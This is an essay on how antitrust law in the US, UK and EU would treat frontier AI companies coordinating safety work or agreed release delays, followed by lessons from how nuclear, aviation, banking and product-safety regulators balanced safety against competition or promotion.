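The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and standard-setting bodies, and it limits damages to actual losses if the participants notify the government. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about research and testing, but the Act would not protect an agreement about when each company sells its own models.

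Such a deal is the riskiest of the three for the companies. Suppose the four defendants agreed that none would release a more capable model for six months. Customers would lose six months of improvements, and each company could relax because its rivals were waiting too. A 1969 case is a bad precedent for the companies. The Justice Department accused America's big carmakers of conspiring to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their joint work as an effort to solve smog, and they settled without a trial.

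A court might condemn the six-month delay outright. The companies would reply that judges have little experience with such agreements and should apply the rule of reason. Even then, they would need to show that the delay benefits competition, and *Professional Engineers* seems to rule out safety, their actual reason, as a justification. They might instead claim that a disaster would destroy public trust in AI and shrink the market for everyone. That has some truth in it, but a judge could easily see it as the engineers' safety argument restated in business terms.

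Part of Amodei's proposal looks rather like a testing standard, because every company would wait until evaluators had checked its safeguards, and the length of the wait would depend on the model. But if the companies also agree how quickly their models may improve, they have agreed to limit competition, even if the limit is wise.

### Exemption, guidance or no special treatment

In a Lawfare article, supporters of legal protection argued that fear of antitrust enforcement alone can stop companies from cooperating. They suggested that Congress could write safe harbours for safety work, perhaps modelled on the exemption for cyber threat information. Treble damages make this fear reasonable. An executive who agrees to a useful safety meeting gets little credit if nothing goes wrong, but may cost the company billions if a court later calls the meeting a conspiracy.

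Most politicians and officials who have commented on an antitrust exemption dislike the idea. Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give one to the most powerful companies in history. Donald Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation. His administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors away, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere when they asked for regulation and antitrust exemptions at once, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

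Critics of big technology companies tend to agree with him. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the Washington Monthly, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepted that a commercial race could end badly but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has an interest in asking everyone to slow down. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass AI safety laws without protecting leading companies from competition.

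This dispute gives too much weight to the companies' motives. A sincere chief executive can leave, and the next one may use the exemption to delay a price war. Even an insincere request might lead to rules that reduce a real danger. Congress would do better to ask what the companies could do under an exemption and who would notice if they misused it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts whether rivals that coordinate the release of new AI capabilities for safety reasons need special protection, and published the answers in *AI & Antitrust* on 17 November 2026. Almost none of the experts wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer was that courts can use existing principles but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The Chamber didn't give names or exact numbers, so the answers are better evidence of the arguments than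 of how many experts hold each view.

Some of the experts suggested that the antitrust agencies issue letters case by case. A group of companies can describe its plan to the Justice Department, which replies with a "business review letter" stating whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC can issue advisory opinions. One expert wanted these replies to be prompt. The agencies have promised quick replies before. In the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, they committed to answering requests about pandemic projects within seven days.

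However, a letter from the agencies does not stop anyone else from suing. This makes the experts' favourite solution weakest against the kind of lawsuit the companies are facing, since the plaintiffs in *Buist* are private customers. The agencies could approve a plan in a week, and the companies might still spend years defending it in court. A favourable letter might influence a judge, but only Congress can take away the customers' right to sue.

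One expert questioned whether competition regulators should handle safety at all. If officials approve a harmful agreement because it makes AI safer, they have to weigh lost competition against a completely different kind of benefit. The expert thought *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids this weighing, and called it "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". Officials who made such an exception for safety might also have to make one for every other fashionable cause.

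That seems right for an agreed delay, because the FTC has no way to judge whether six months would prevent a disaster or merely inconvenience customers. The agencies could still explain which information developers may exchange, who should attend a meeting and what attendees must never discuss, without judging the danger. This expert also preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can change their guidance more easily than Congress can change a law.

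Another expert opposed an exemption for a different reason. This expert argued that major developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep people safe, so the government should regulate them in advance. On this view, an exemption is worrying more because companies would choose their own rules than because they would cooperate too much.

If Congress does want an exemption, it could divide the work. A safety body would decide whether a danger justified cooperation and send someone to the companies' meetings. The antitrust agencies would check that the companies did not discuss prices or customers and did not exclude smaller developers. The exemption should also expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it, because an agreement that makes sense for one generation of models may only shield established companies from competition in the next.

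### Britain, the EU and the climate exception

An agreed slowdown is at least as suspect under British and EU law. Both list agreements to limit or control "technical development" as an example of what they forbid. In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement.

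But Britain and the EU give companies a defence if their agreement meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restriction on competition must be necessary to achieve that benefit, and the agreement must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. In principle, companies can use this defence for any kind of agreement, but it will rarely succeed for a serious restriction.

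AI safety agreements are likely to have trouble showing that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. Officials normally look at the people who buy the product, but many of those harmed by a severe AI failure may never have bought any AI. The CMA faced the same difficulty with climate change, where a cleaner product may cost its buyers more but help everybody.

The CMA gave an answer in its *Green Agreements Guidance* of October 2023, a month after its first report on foundation models. Rivals that agree to fight climate change may count the benefits to all British consumers, including people who never buy the product. For example, delivery firms that agree to replace their diesel vans and charge slightly more can weigh the lower emissions for the whole country against the higher price their customers pay. For other environmental aims, the benefits still have to reach the product's own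 buyers.

For AI, the result could depend on whether regulators count the benefits to everyone or only to subscribers. Suppose ten million people in Britain subscribe to AI assistants, and a three-month delay costs each of them £15 in lost improvements, or £150 million in total, but makes a £100 billion cyber-attack one percentage point less likely. That reduction in risk is worth £1 billion on average. If the attack would hurt everyone equally, the subscribers, about a seventh of the population, get roughly £143 million of the benefit. The delay therefore costs slightly more than it is worth to subscribers, but its benefit to the whole population is more than six times its cost.

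The CMA could therefore copy its climate rule and let developers count benefits to the whole public. The case would still depend on the one percentage point, which CMA officials have no good way to estimate. Climate benefits are easier to assess because companies can measure emissions in tonnes and Parliament has set a legal target for cutting them. Severe AI risk has no common unit, and British law does not define how much of it is acceptable. AISI could advise the CMA, but on present evidence its estimate might range from almost no benefit to an enormous one.

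The CMA's procedure would be easier to copy than its calculations. Companies planning an environmental agreement can ask the CMA for informal advice before they start. If they disclose everything relevant and follow the advice, the CMA does not expect to fine them later. An early request came from the Fairtrade Foundation, which wanted supermarkets to make longer commitments to buy Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa. A similar service for AI would suit joint testing and threat reports well, but, as in America, customers could still sue.

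The Commission was more cautious than the CMA. Its 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors let companies count benefits to wider society only when the product's buyers make up a substantial part of the people who benefit. That might be easier to show for a danger that would hit nearly everyone than for one that threatened a single hospital. The guidelines' definition of sustainability includes human rights and resilient infrastructure as well as the environment, so a developer could at least try to fit AI safety into it.

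British ministers can also exclude agreements from the main ban on anti-competitive deals for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", which could be faster. In March 2020 they used this power to let supermarkets share staff, vans and information about stock during the pandemic, but not information about costs or prices. The minister judged the emergency, so the CMA did not have to. Ministers could do the same for AI developers on AISI's advice. However, a British order would not protect the companies in California, so it would be of limited use by itself for an agreement among four American developers.

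### Letting the government set the pace

Under American law, the companies would face much less legal risk if they asked the government to order a slowdown instead of agreeing to one among themselves. Companies may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. If Congress then ordered every developer to wait, the developers would not need an agreement, and no judge would have to decide whether safety excuses one.

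Encouragement from officials is not enough to protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. By the end of September several major AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed an accord with the White House, which also supported placing evaluators inside companies. But the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved. Courts could reject the same defense from developers that use the accord to settle release dates among themselves.

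In November Amodei put more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier itself. Amodei suggested that a company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to get ahead.

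This avoids most of the trouble with *Professional Engineers*, because the engineers were also free to ask Congress for a different rule. It does not remove the suspicion that the largest companies are asking for rules that suit them. A 90-day wait would do much less harm to a company with billions in revenue than to a start-up that may run out of money before it ends. Amodei had acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation led to accusations of "regulatory capture", or bending the rules to its own advantage.

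Competition officials could tell Congress which firms the wait would hurt most, while a safety body would have to say how long the evaluators need and which models should wait.

Legislation is slow, and an American law would not bind a developer in Beijing. Congress had not passed Amodei's proposal by early December. Until it does, any of the four companies can lawfully wait 90 days on its own but cannot make its rivals promise to do the same.

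## Combined and divided mandates in nuclear power, aviation, banking and product safety

A law like the one Amodei proposed would need a public body to enforce it, and Congress would need to decide what else that body should do. Legislators have faced this choice before, in industries where a failure can kill people or wipe out their savings. Several times they gave one body conflicting goals and later regretted it, but dividing the goals didn't always work well either.

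### The commission that promoted reactors and licensed them

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible and gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) two jobs. According to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's safety work, the AEC had to encourage the use of nuclear power and regulate its safety. It tried to protect the public without imposing rules so strict that they would hold back a new industry. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak.

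The US Atomic Energy Commission first tried to separate the jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power within one organisation. In 1961 it put different officials in charge of each, and two years later it moved the regulatory staff to a separate site, but the same commissioners still oversaw both.

By 1974 Congress was considering a bill to break up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), senators described the AEC's regulatory division as "weak and undernourished". In 1969 the division received $9 million, or 3.8%, of the AEC's $239 million for regulation and civilian reactor development combined. Its only laboratory was worth $1.7 million, while all the AEC's technical facilities together were worth $9.7 billion.

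The same budget figures show that the AEC had started to respond to its critics. By 1974 the regulators' share had risen to 14%, and their budget had grown faster than the number of plants that companies were running, building or planning. The senators were more worried about the future. The AEC expected the country's 43 reactors to become about 1,000 by the year 2000, and the senators doubted that its regulators could keep up. (The United States actually had 104 reactors that year, so the promoter's forecast was wildly optimistic.)

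Safety tasks also competed with one another for priority. An internal AEC study found that protection of bomb-grade material held by private companies was "entirely inadequate", partly because the regulators gave it lower priority than reactor safety. The committee therefore wanted separate offices of equal rank for protecting material and for reactor safety.

President Gerald Ford signed the law splitting the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974, and its two successors opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Department of Energy, took over development. Both supporters and critics of nuclear power had wanted the split.

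The committee had insisted that the new regulator employ its own safety researchers. It expected the regulator's operating budget to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million in a year, mostly because the regulator would pay for safety research. Under the original bill, the regulator would have had to rely on outside contractors or the development agency's staff. A new AI regulator would face a similar problem if its only evidence came from the companies it regulated.

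Four years after the NRC opened, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, though without a major release of dangerous radiation. Afterwards the NRC put much more emphasis on training operators and on small equipment failures that could grow into severe accidents, which suggests that it had paid too little attention to both before. The split had removed one reason for neglecting safety, but regulators could still miss dangers.

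Later critics complained that the NRC was too cautious. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform it, including a "near-death experience" in the 1990s. Fifty years after Congress separated safety from promotion, politicians brought some of the promotion back. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. A year later President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

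### Why the measurable task wins

Economists have a theory of why a body with two jobs may neglect one of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a principal, such as an employer, who hires an agent to do several tasks. The agent decides how much effort to put into each. The principal benefits from the work but sees only signals of the effort, which may contain errors, and some tasks may produce no usable signal.

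The agent's pay is αx + β, where x is the measured result, α is the reward for each unit of x and β is a fixed wage. In the version of the model most relevant here, how burdensome the agent finds the work depends only on the total effort, so an hour spent on one task leaves less time for the other. The agent doesn't mind working up to a certain point, and will work that much for a fixed wage and divide the time between the tasks as the principal asks.

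Their example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. If the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all the effort into finishing on time, because an hour of careful work earns nothing extra. The owner does better to pay a fixed fee, even though punctuality is desirable and easy to measure.

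When tasks compete less completely, the best reward for the measured task is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ is the value to the principal of slightly more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the agent does more of it. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the size of the measurement error. When setting the reward, the principal has to subtract the value lost when effort moves away from the unmeasured task. But if the two tasks make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger.

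A regulator's success might be measured by how far it lowers market prices, but not by how well it prevents rare accidents. Suppose a regulator has 100 staff, and an accident would cost the public £10 billion.

| | All 100 staff on prices | 50 on prices, 50 on accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' savings each year | £200 million | £150 million |
| Chance of an accident each year | 5% | 1% |
| Average yearly cost of accidents | £500 million | £100 million |
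| Net result for the public | −£300 million | +£50 million |

The public is £350 million a year better off on average if the regulator divides its staff. But ministers can see the savings every year, while accidents are rare. If ministers pay the regulator's chief executive £1,000 for each £1 million saved, the chief executive earns £200,000 by ignoring accidents and £150,000 by dividing the staff. Cutting the bonus to £1 for each £1 million would reduce the temptation, but the chief executive would still earn more by ignoring accidents.

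Ministers could also try to punish accidents, but they could infer little from a clean record about how careful a chief executive had been. One who ignored safety for a five-year term would still have a 77% chance of leaving without an accident, compared with 95% for one who divided the staff. Dividing the staff reduces the yearly chance of an accident by four percentage points, so a fine would have to exceed £1.25 million to outweigh the £50,000 bonus lost each year, and few people would take a public job on those terms.

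Paying the chief executive a fixed salary would be simpler. Ministers could also split the job in two. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, then offer the first stronger incentives. Their theory therefore supports a separate safety body, but the evidence they cite comes from companies, such as electronics firms choosing between their own sales staff and independent representatives.

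Heads of regulators rarely earn bonuses for lower prices, but legislators can question them in public or change their budgets. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, uses the theory to predict that American agencies will neglect goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even if the industry hasn't captured the agency and its staff share the legislature's aims. The US Forest Service, for example, could count the timber it sold much more easily than measure the health of wildlife, and it favoured timber for decades.

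The CMA has long had a target of saving consumers at least £10 for every £1 it spends. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for catastrophes that didn't happen, so AI safety might do badly when the CMA divides up its money and staff each year.

Biber considers splitting agencies but doubts that it will work everywhere, because some goals are too closely connected. Separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land would make little sense, since they would have to settle every conflict over its use. A decision to release an AI model is similar, because it affects competition, privacy and safety at once. Separate bodies can study those effects, but someone eventually has to decide whether the company may release the model.

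### Aviation after 1996

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had two jobs much like the AEC's. A 1958 law required it to promote civil aviation and regulate its safety, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*

Critics attacked this arrangement after a plane belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing budget airline, crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had wrongly sent oxygen generators as cargo, and they started a fire. Investigators blamed the contractor and the airline, but also the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

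Congress acted within months. Section 401 of the aviation law it passed that autumn, *104th Congress Public Law 264*, was headed "Elimination of dual mandate". But Congress mostly changed the wording, and didn't split the FAA as it had split the AEC. As Biber notes, the FAA's head still had to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". The members who negotiated the final law said they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. They wanted to address a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety.

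American airlines became much safer over the next two decades. Better technology and the sharing of safety data between airlines and regulators can explain much of this, so the new wording probably contributed little. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

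The FAA no longer had a duty to promote the industry by then, but it still relied on Boeing's employees for much of its certification work. Officials can come to share a company's priorities through daily contact, whatever their statutory duties. To change their behaviour, a legislature has to change who does the work, what managers reward and who can challenge a decision.

### Banking and a ranking of goals

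Britain's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had to make sure that banks were sound and treated customers fairly. It also had to consider competition and the country's position as a financial centre.

In September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, and a year later the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). In a 2011 report on RBS, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) admitted that it had paid too little attention to whether banks had enough capital and cash, and had given priority to how they treated customers. It also described political pressure to regulate with a "light touch". This fits the multitask theory well, because a regulator sees customer complaints every day but seldom sees a large bank collapse.

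But the structure can't be the whole explanation. The Netherlands had already divided these two jobs between separate bodies and still had to rescue its banks in 2008. The United States had several banking regulators, and they failed too.

On 1 April 2013 two bodies replaced the Financial Services Authority. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, became responsible for the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority took over the treatment of customers and the conduct of markets. Parliament gave each a competition objective, but the two objectives had different weight.

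Promoting effective competition in consumers' interests is one of the FCA's three main operational objectives. For the PRA, competition is a secondary objective, which it must advance as far as is reasonably possible while pursuing its main objective of keeping firms sound. The two goals can conflict when somebody wants to open a small bank. If officials let the bank start with less capital, existing banks get a new competitor, but the new bank is more likely to fail. PRA officials should put soundness first in such a conflict because competition is secondary.

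The PRA and FCA have made it easier to start a bank by setting up a joint unit that guides applicants, and the PRA has written simpler rules for small banks. The PRA can promote competition and still do its main job because it can reduce small banks' paperwork without letting them become reckless. In case the two regulators conflict, Parliament gave the PRA the power to order the FCA not to take an action that might threaten financial stability.

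British banks have been more stable since 2013, but governments around the world also made banks hold more capital after the crisis, so it is hard to say how much the new structure helped. Even with its narrower mandate, the FCA failed seriously over London Capital & Finance, a firm that sold risky investments to more than 11,000 people and collapsed in 2019. An inquiry led by a former judge found that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively.

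When Parliament replaced the FSA, it dropped the instruction to consider Britain's competitive position, which many people blamed for the FSA's light-touch regulation. In 2023 it gave both the PRA and the FCA a secondary objective to support the economy's international competitiveness and growth. As with the NRC, the promotional goal returned after memories of the disaster had faded.

### One body for prices and dangerous products

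Australia's competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), also deals with consumer law and the safety of ordinary consumer goods, which shows that safety does not always need its own body. Suppliers must report within two days if they learn that a product may have caused a death, serious injury or serious illness. The ACCC can negotiate a recall. It can also advise a minister to order a recall, ban the product or set a safety standard.

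Its largest case concerned airbags made by the Japanese company Takata, which could explode and throw pieces of metal at the driver. Carmakers had recalled many vehicles voluntarily, but progress was slow, and in 2017 one of the airbags killed a driver in Sydney. The ACCC investigated and recommended a compulsory recall, which a minister ordered in February 2018. The recall covered about three million vehicles. By the end of 2020 manufacturers had replaced or accounted for nearly all the airbags.

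The ACCC also sued Mercedes-Benz's Australian business because staff had played down the danger when they spoke to car owners, and the company later agreed to pay a penalty. Consumer protection made safety enforcement easier here, since investigators who can prove that a company misled its customers can use that skill in both kinds of case. In the multitask model, such complementary tasks belong in the same agency. Officials could also count the airbags that companies had replaced and those still on the road, so ministers could judge the ACCC's progress without waiting for another death.

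The arrangement has limits. Australia has separate regulators for medicines and aviation, where the technical questions are harder, and in 2021 its transport department took over vehicle recalls from the ACCC. The law also lacked a general ban on selling unsafe goods, which the ACCC asked for. Without one, officials often had to wait for evidence of injuries before they could act. Three Australian children had died after swallowing button batteries by the time the government adopted compulsory safety standards for them in 2020.

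The Australian model could suit the consumer harms of AI reasonably well, but severe AI risk lacks the features that helped the ACCC deal with faulty airbags. Near-catastrophes are harder to count than faulty airbags, and a company can't recall an open-weight model.

### What happens after a split or a merger

Ministers who redraw the boundaries between regulators still have to make officials work together. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, give three reasons why merging American agencies can't solve every overlap. Legislators and interest groups defend existing agencies, so Congress seldom has the will to merge them. A president has limited power to merge them without Congress. And a merger may just move the conflict inside a larger organisation.

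After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Congress combined government functions spread across more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Agencies still disputed who handled drug trafficking, and government auditors warned that agents might duplicate investigations or even endanger one another. Freeman and Rossi expected similar problems from plans to merge the many American financial regulators, and thought that good coordination and shared information might matter more than the number of agencies.

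Rules on consultation between agencies differ in how much they bind the agency that makes the decision. The weakest make consultation optional. Under one American statute, for example, the environmental regulator "may consult" other agencies before it approves a pesticide. Stronger rules require the agency to consult another body and respond publicly to the advice, or to follow that advice unless it can justify a different course. The strongest require it to get another agency's agreement before it can act.

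A duty to consult can give the consulted body more power than the law formally grants it. American agencies must consult wildlife officials before major actions that could endanger protected species. An agency can formally reject their advice, but doing so may expose it to penalties and make its decision easier to overturn in court. Wildlife officials therefore have something close to a veto, though the arrangement also causes more lawsuits and delay.

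Informal contact can help too. For 25 years, career officials from several American departments met regularly over lunch to exchange information and discuss common problems. Such a group costs almost nothing to run, but it depends on its members, and outsiders can't easily find out what they agreed.

The PRA's power over the FCA is a precedent for letting an AI safety regulator block a CMA order to share a dangerous model. In less serious cases, Parliament could require the CMA to publish a reply to any safety advice it receives.

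### Growth duties and the letter to 19 regulators

The nuclear and aviation cases don't show that a competition regulator would be bad at safety. The AEC and FAA had to promote an industry, while the CMA has to promote competition within one. If an AI company doubled its sales by driving out its rivals, an official promoting the industry might be pleased, but a competition official would want to investigate. Competition regulators also fine large companies and block their mergers, so they have less reason than the AEC had to treat the industry's success as their own.

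Banking is the closer comparison. The PRA's experience suggests that competition and safety can conflict even when the regulator has no mandate to promote the industry, but also that Parliament can rank them. A similar ranking would help if Parliament ever gave the CMA a safety duty, though officials would still need the expertise to apply it.

The British government has given its regulators a goal closer to the AEC's. In January 2025 it replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. In May it published a strategic steer, a statement of priorities that the CMA should consider but doesn't legally have to follow. Ministers wanted the CMA to support economic growth, which they called their overriding national priority.

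The CMA promised to work faster, aiming to cut the preliminary stage of merger cases from an average of 65 working days to 40 and to clear simple mergers in 25 working days instead of 35. Companies benefit from quick answers. But ministers can check review times every month, while the higher prices from a wrongly approved merger may take years to appear. The steer could therefore weaken the CMA's competition work, even before anyone adds AI safety to its duties.

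Ministers went further with AI. In a letter of 28 January 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) asked regulators to help people adopt AI safely. Each regulator was to publish a plan by May and then report every year on how its approach had "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI". *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (DSIT and DBT, 2026) lists the 19 recipients. They include the CMA, the FCA and the PRA, but also bodies that exist largely to protect people, such as the Health and Safety Executive, the medicines regulator (MHRA) and the Civil Aviation Authority.

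Some of the requests could improve safety as well as growth. Regulators were to explain how existing rules apply to AI, which helps companies obey them. They were to consider sandboxes, where companies try out new products under supervision. They were also to make sure their approval procedures could handle products that change after approval, as AI software often does. Slow approval can also harm patients, for example if a hospital has to wait a year for software that finds cancers earlier.

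Kendall and Kyle wrote that AI adoption depends on people's confidence in its safety, but they asked regulators for "transparent metrics" on innovation and growth, and for changes that would remove regulatory barriers. The weakness is that they did not also ask for figures on accidents, near misses or dangerous products that a regulator had stopped.

Suppose the MHRA approves 30 AI medical devices one year and 45 the next. It can put that increase in its annual report. If its officials spend three months discovering that another device misses tumours in younger patients, the report may show only a late approval. The extra praise for approvals can influence where officials spend their time, even if nobody tells them to ignore patients.

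The effect may be small. The letter didn't change any regulator's legal duties, and an annual report is a much weaker incentive than a bonus or a budget cut. Many people at safety regulators also care a great deal about preventing accidents. The AEC had a far stronger promotional duty, written into law and backed by laboratories worth billions of dollars.

Still, ministers could easily make the reports more balanced by asking for safety figures alongside the growth figures, such as the number of serious incidents, the time companies took to fix faults and the number of products inspectors tested. These figures would measure consumer harm much better than severe AI risk. A regulator could do well on all of them and still miss a rare catastrophe, so ministers would also need to fund some safety work without expecting yearly results.

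The ministers had told each regulator to prepare its plan with the technology department, which Burnham abolished two months after the plans were due.
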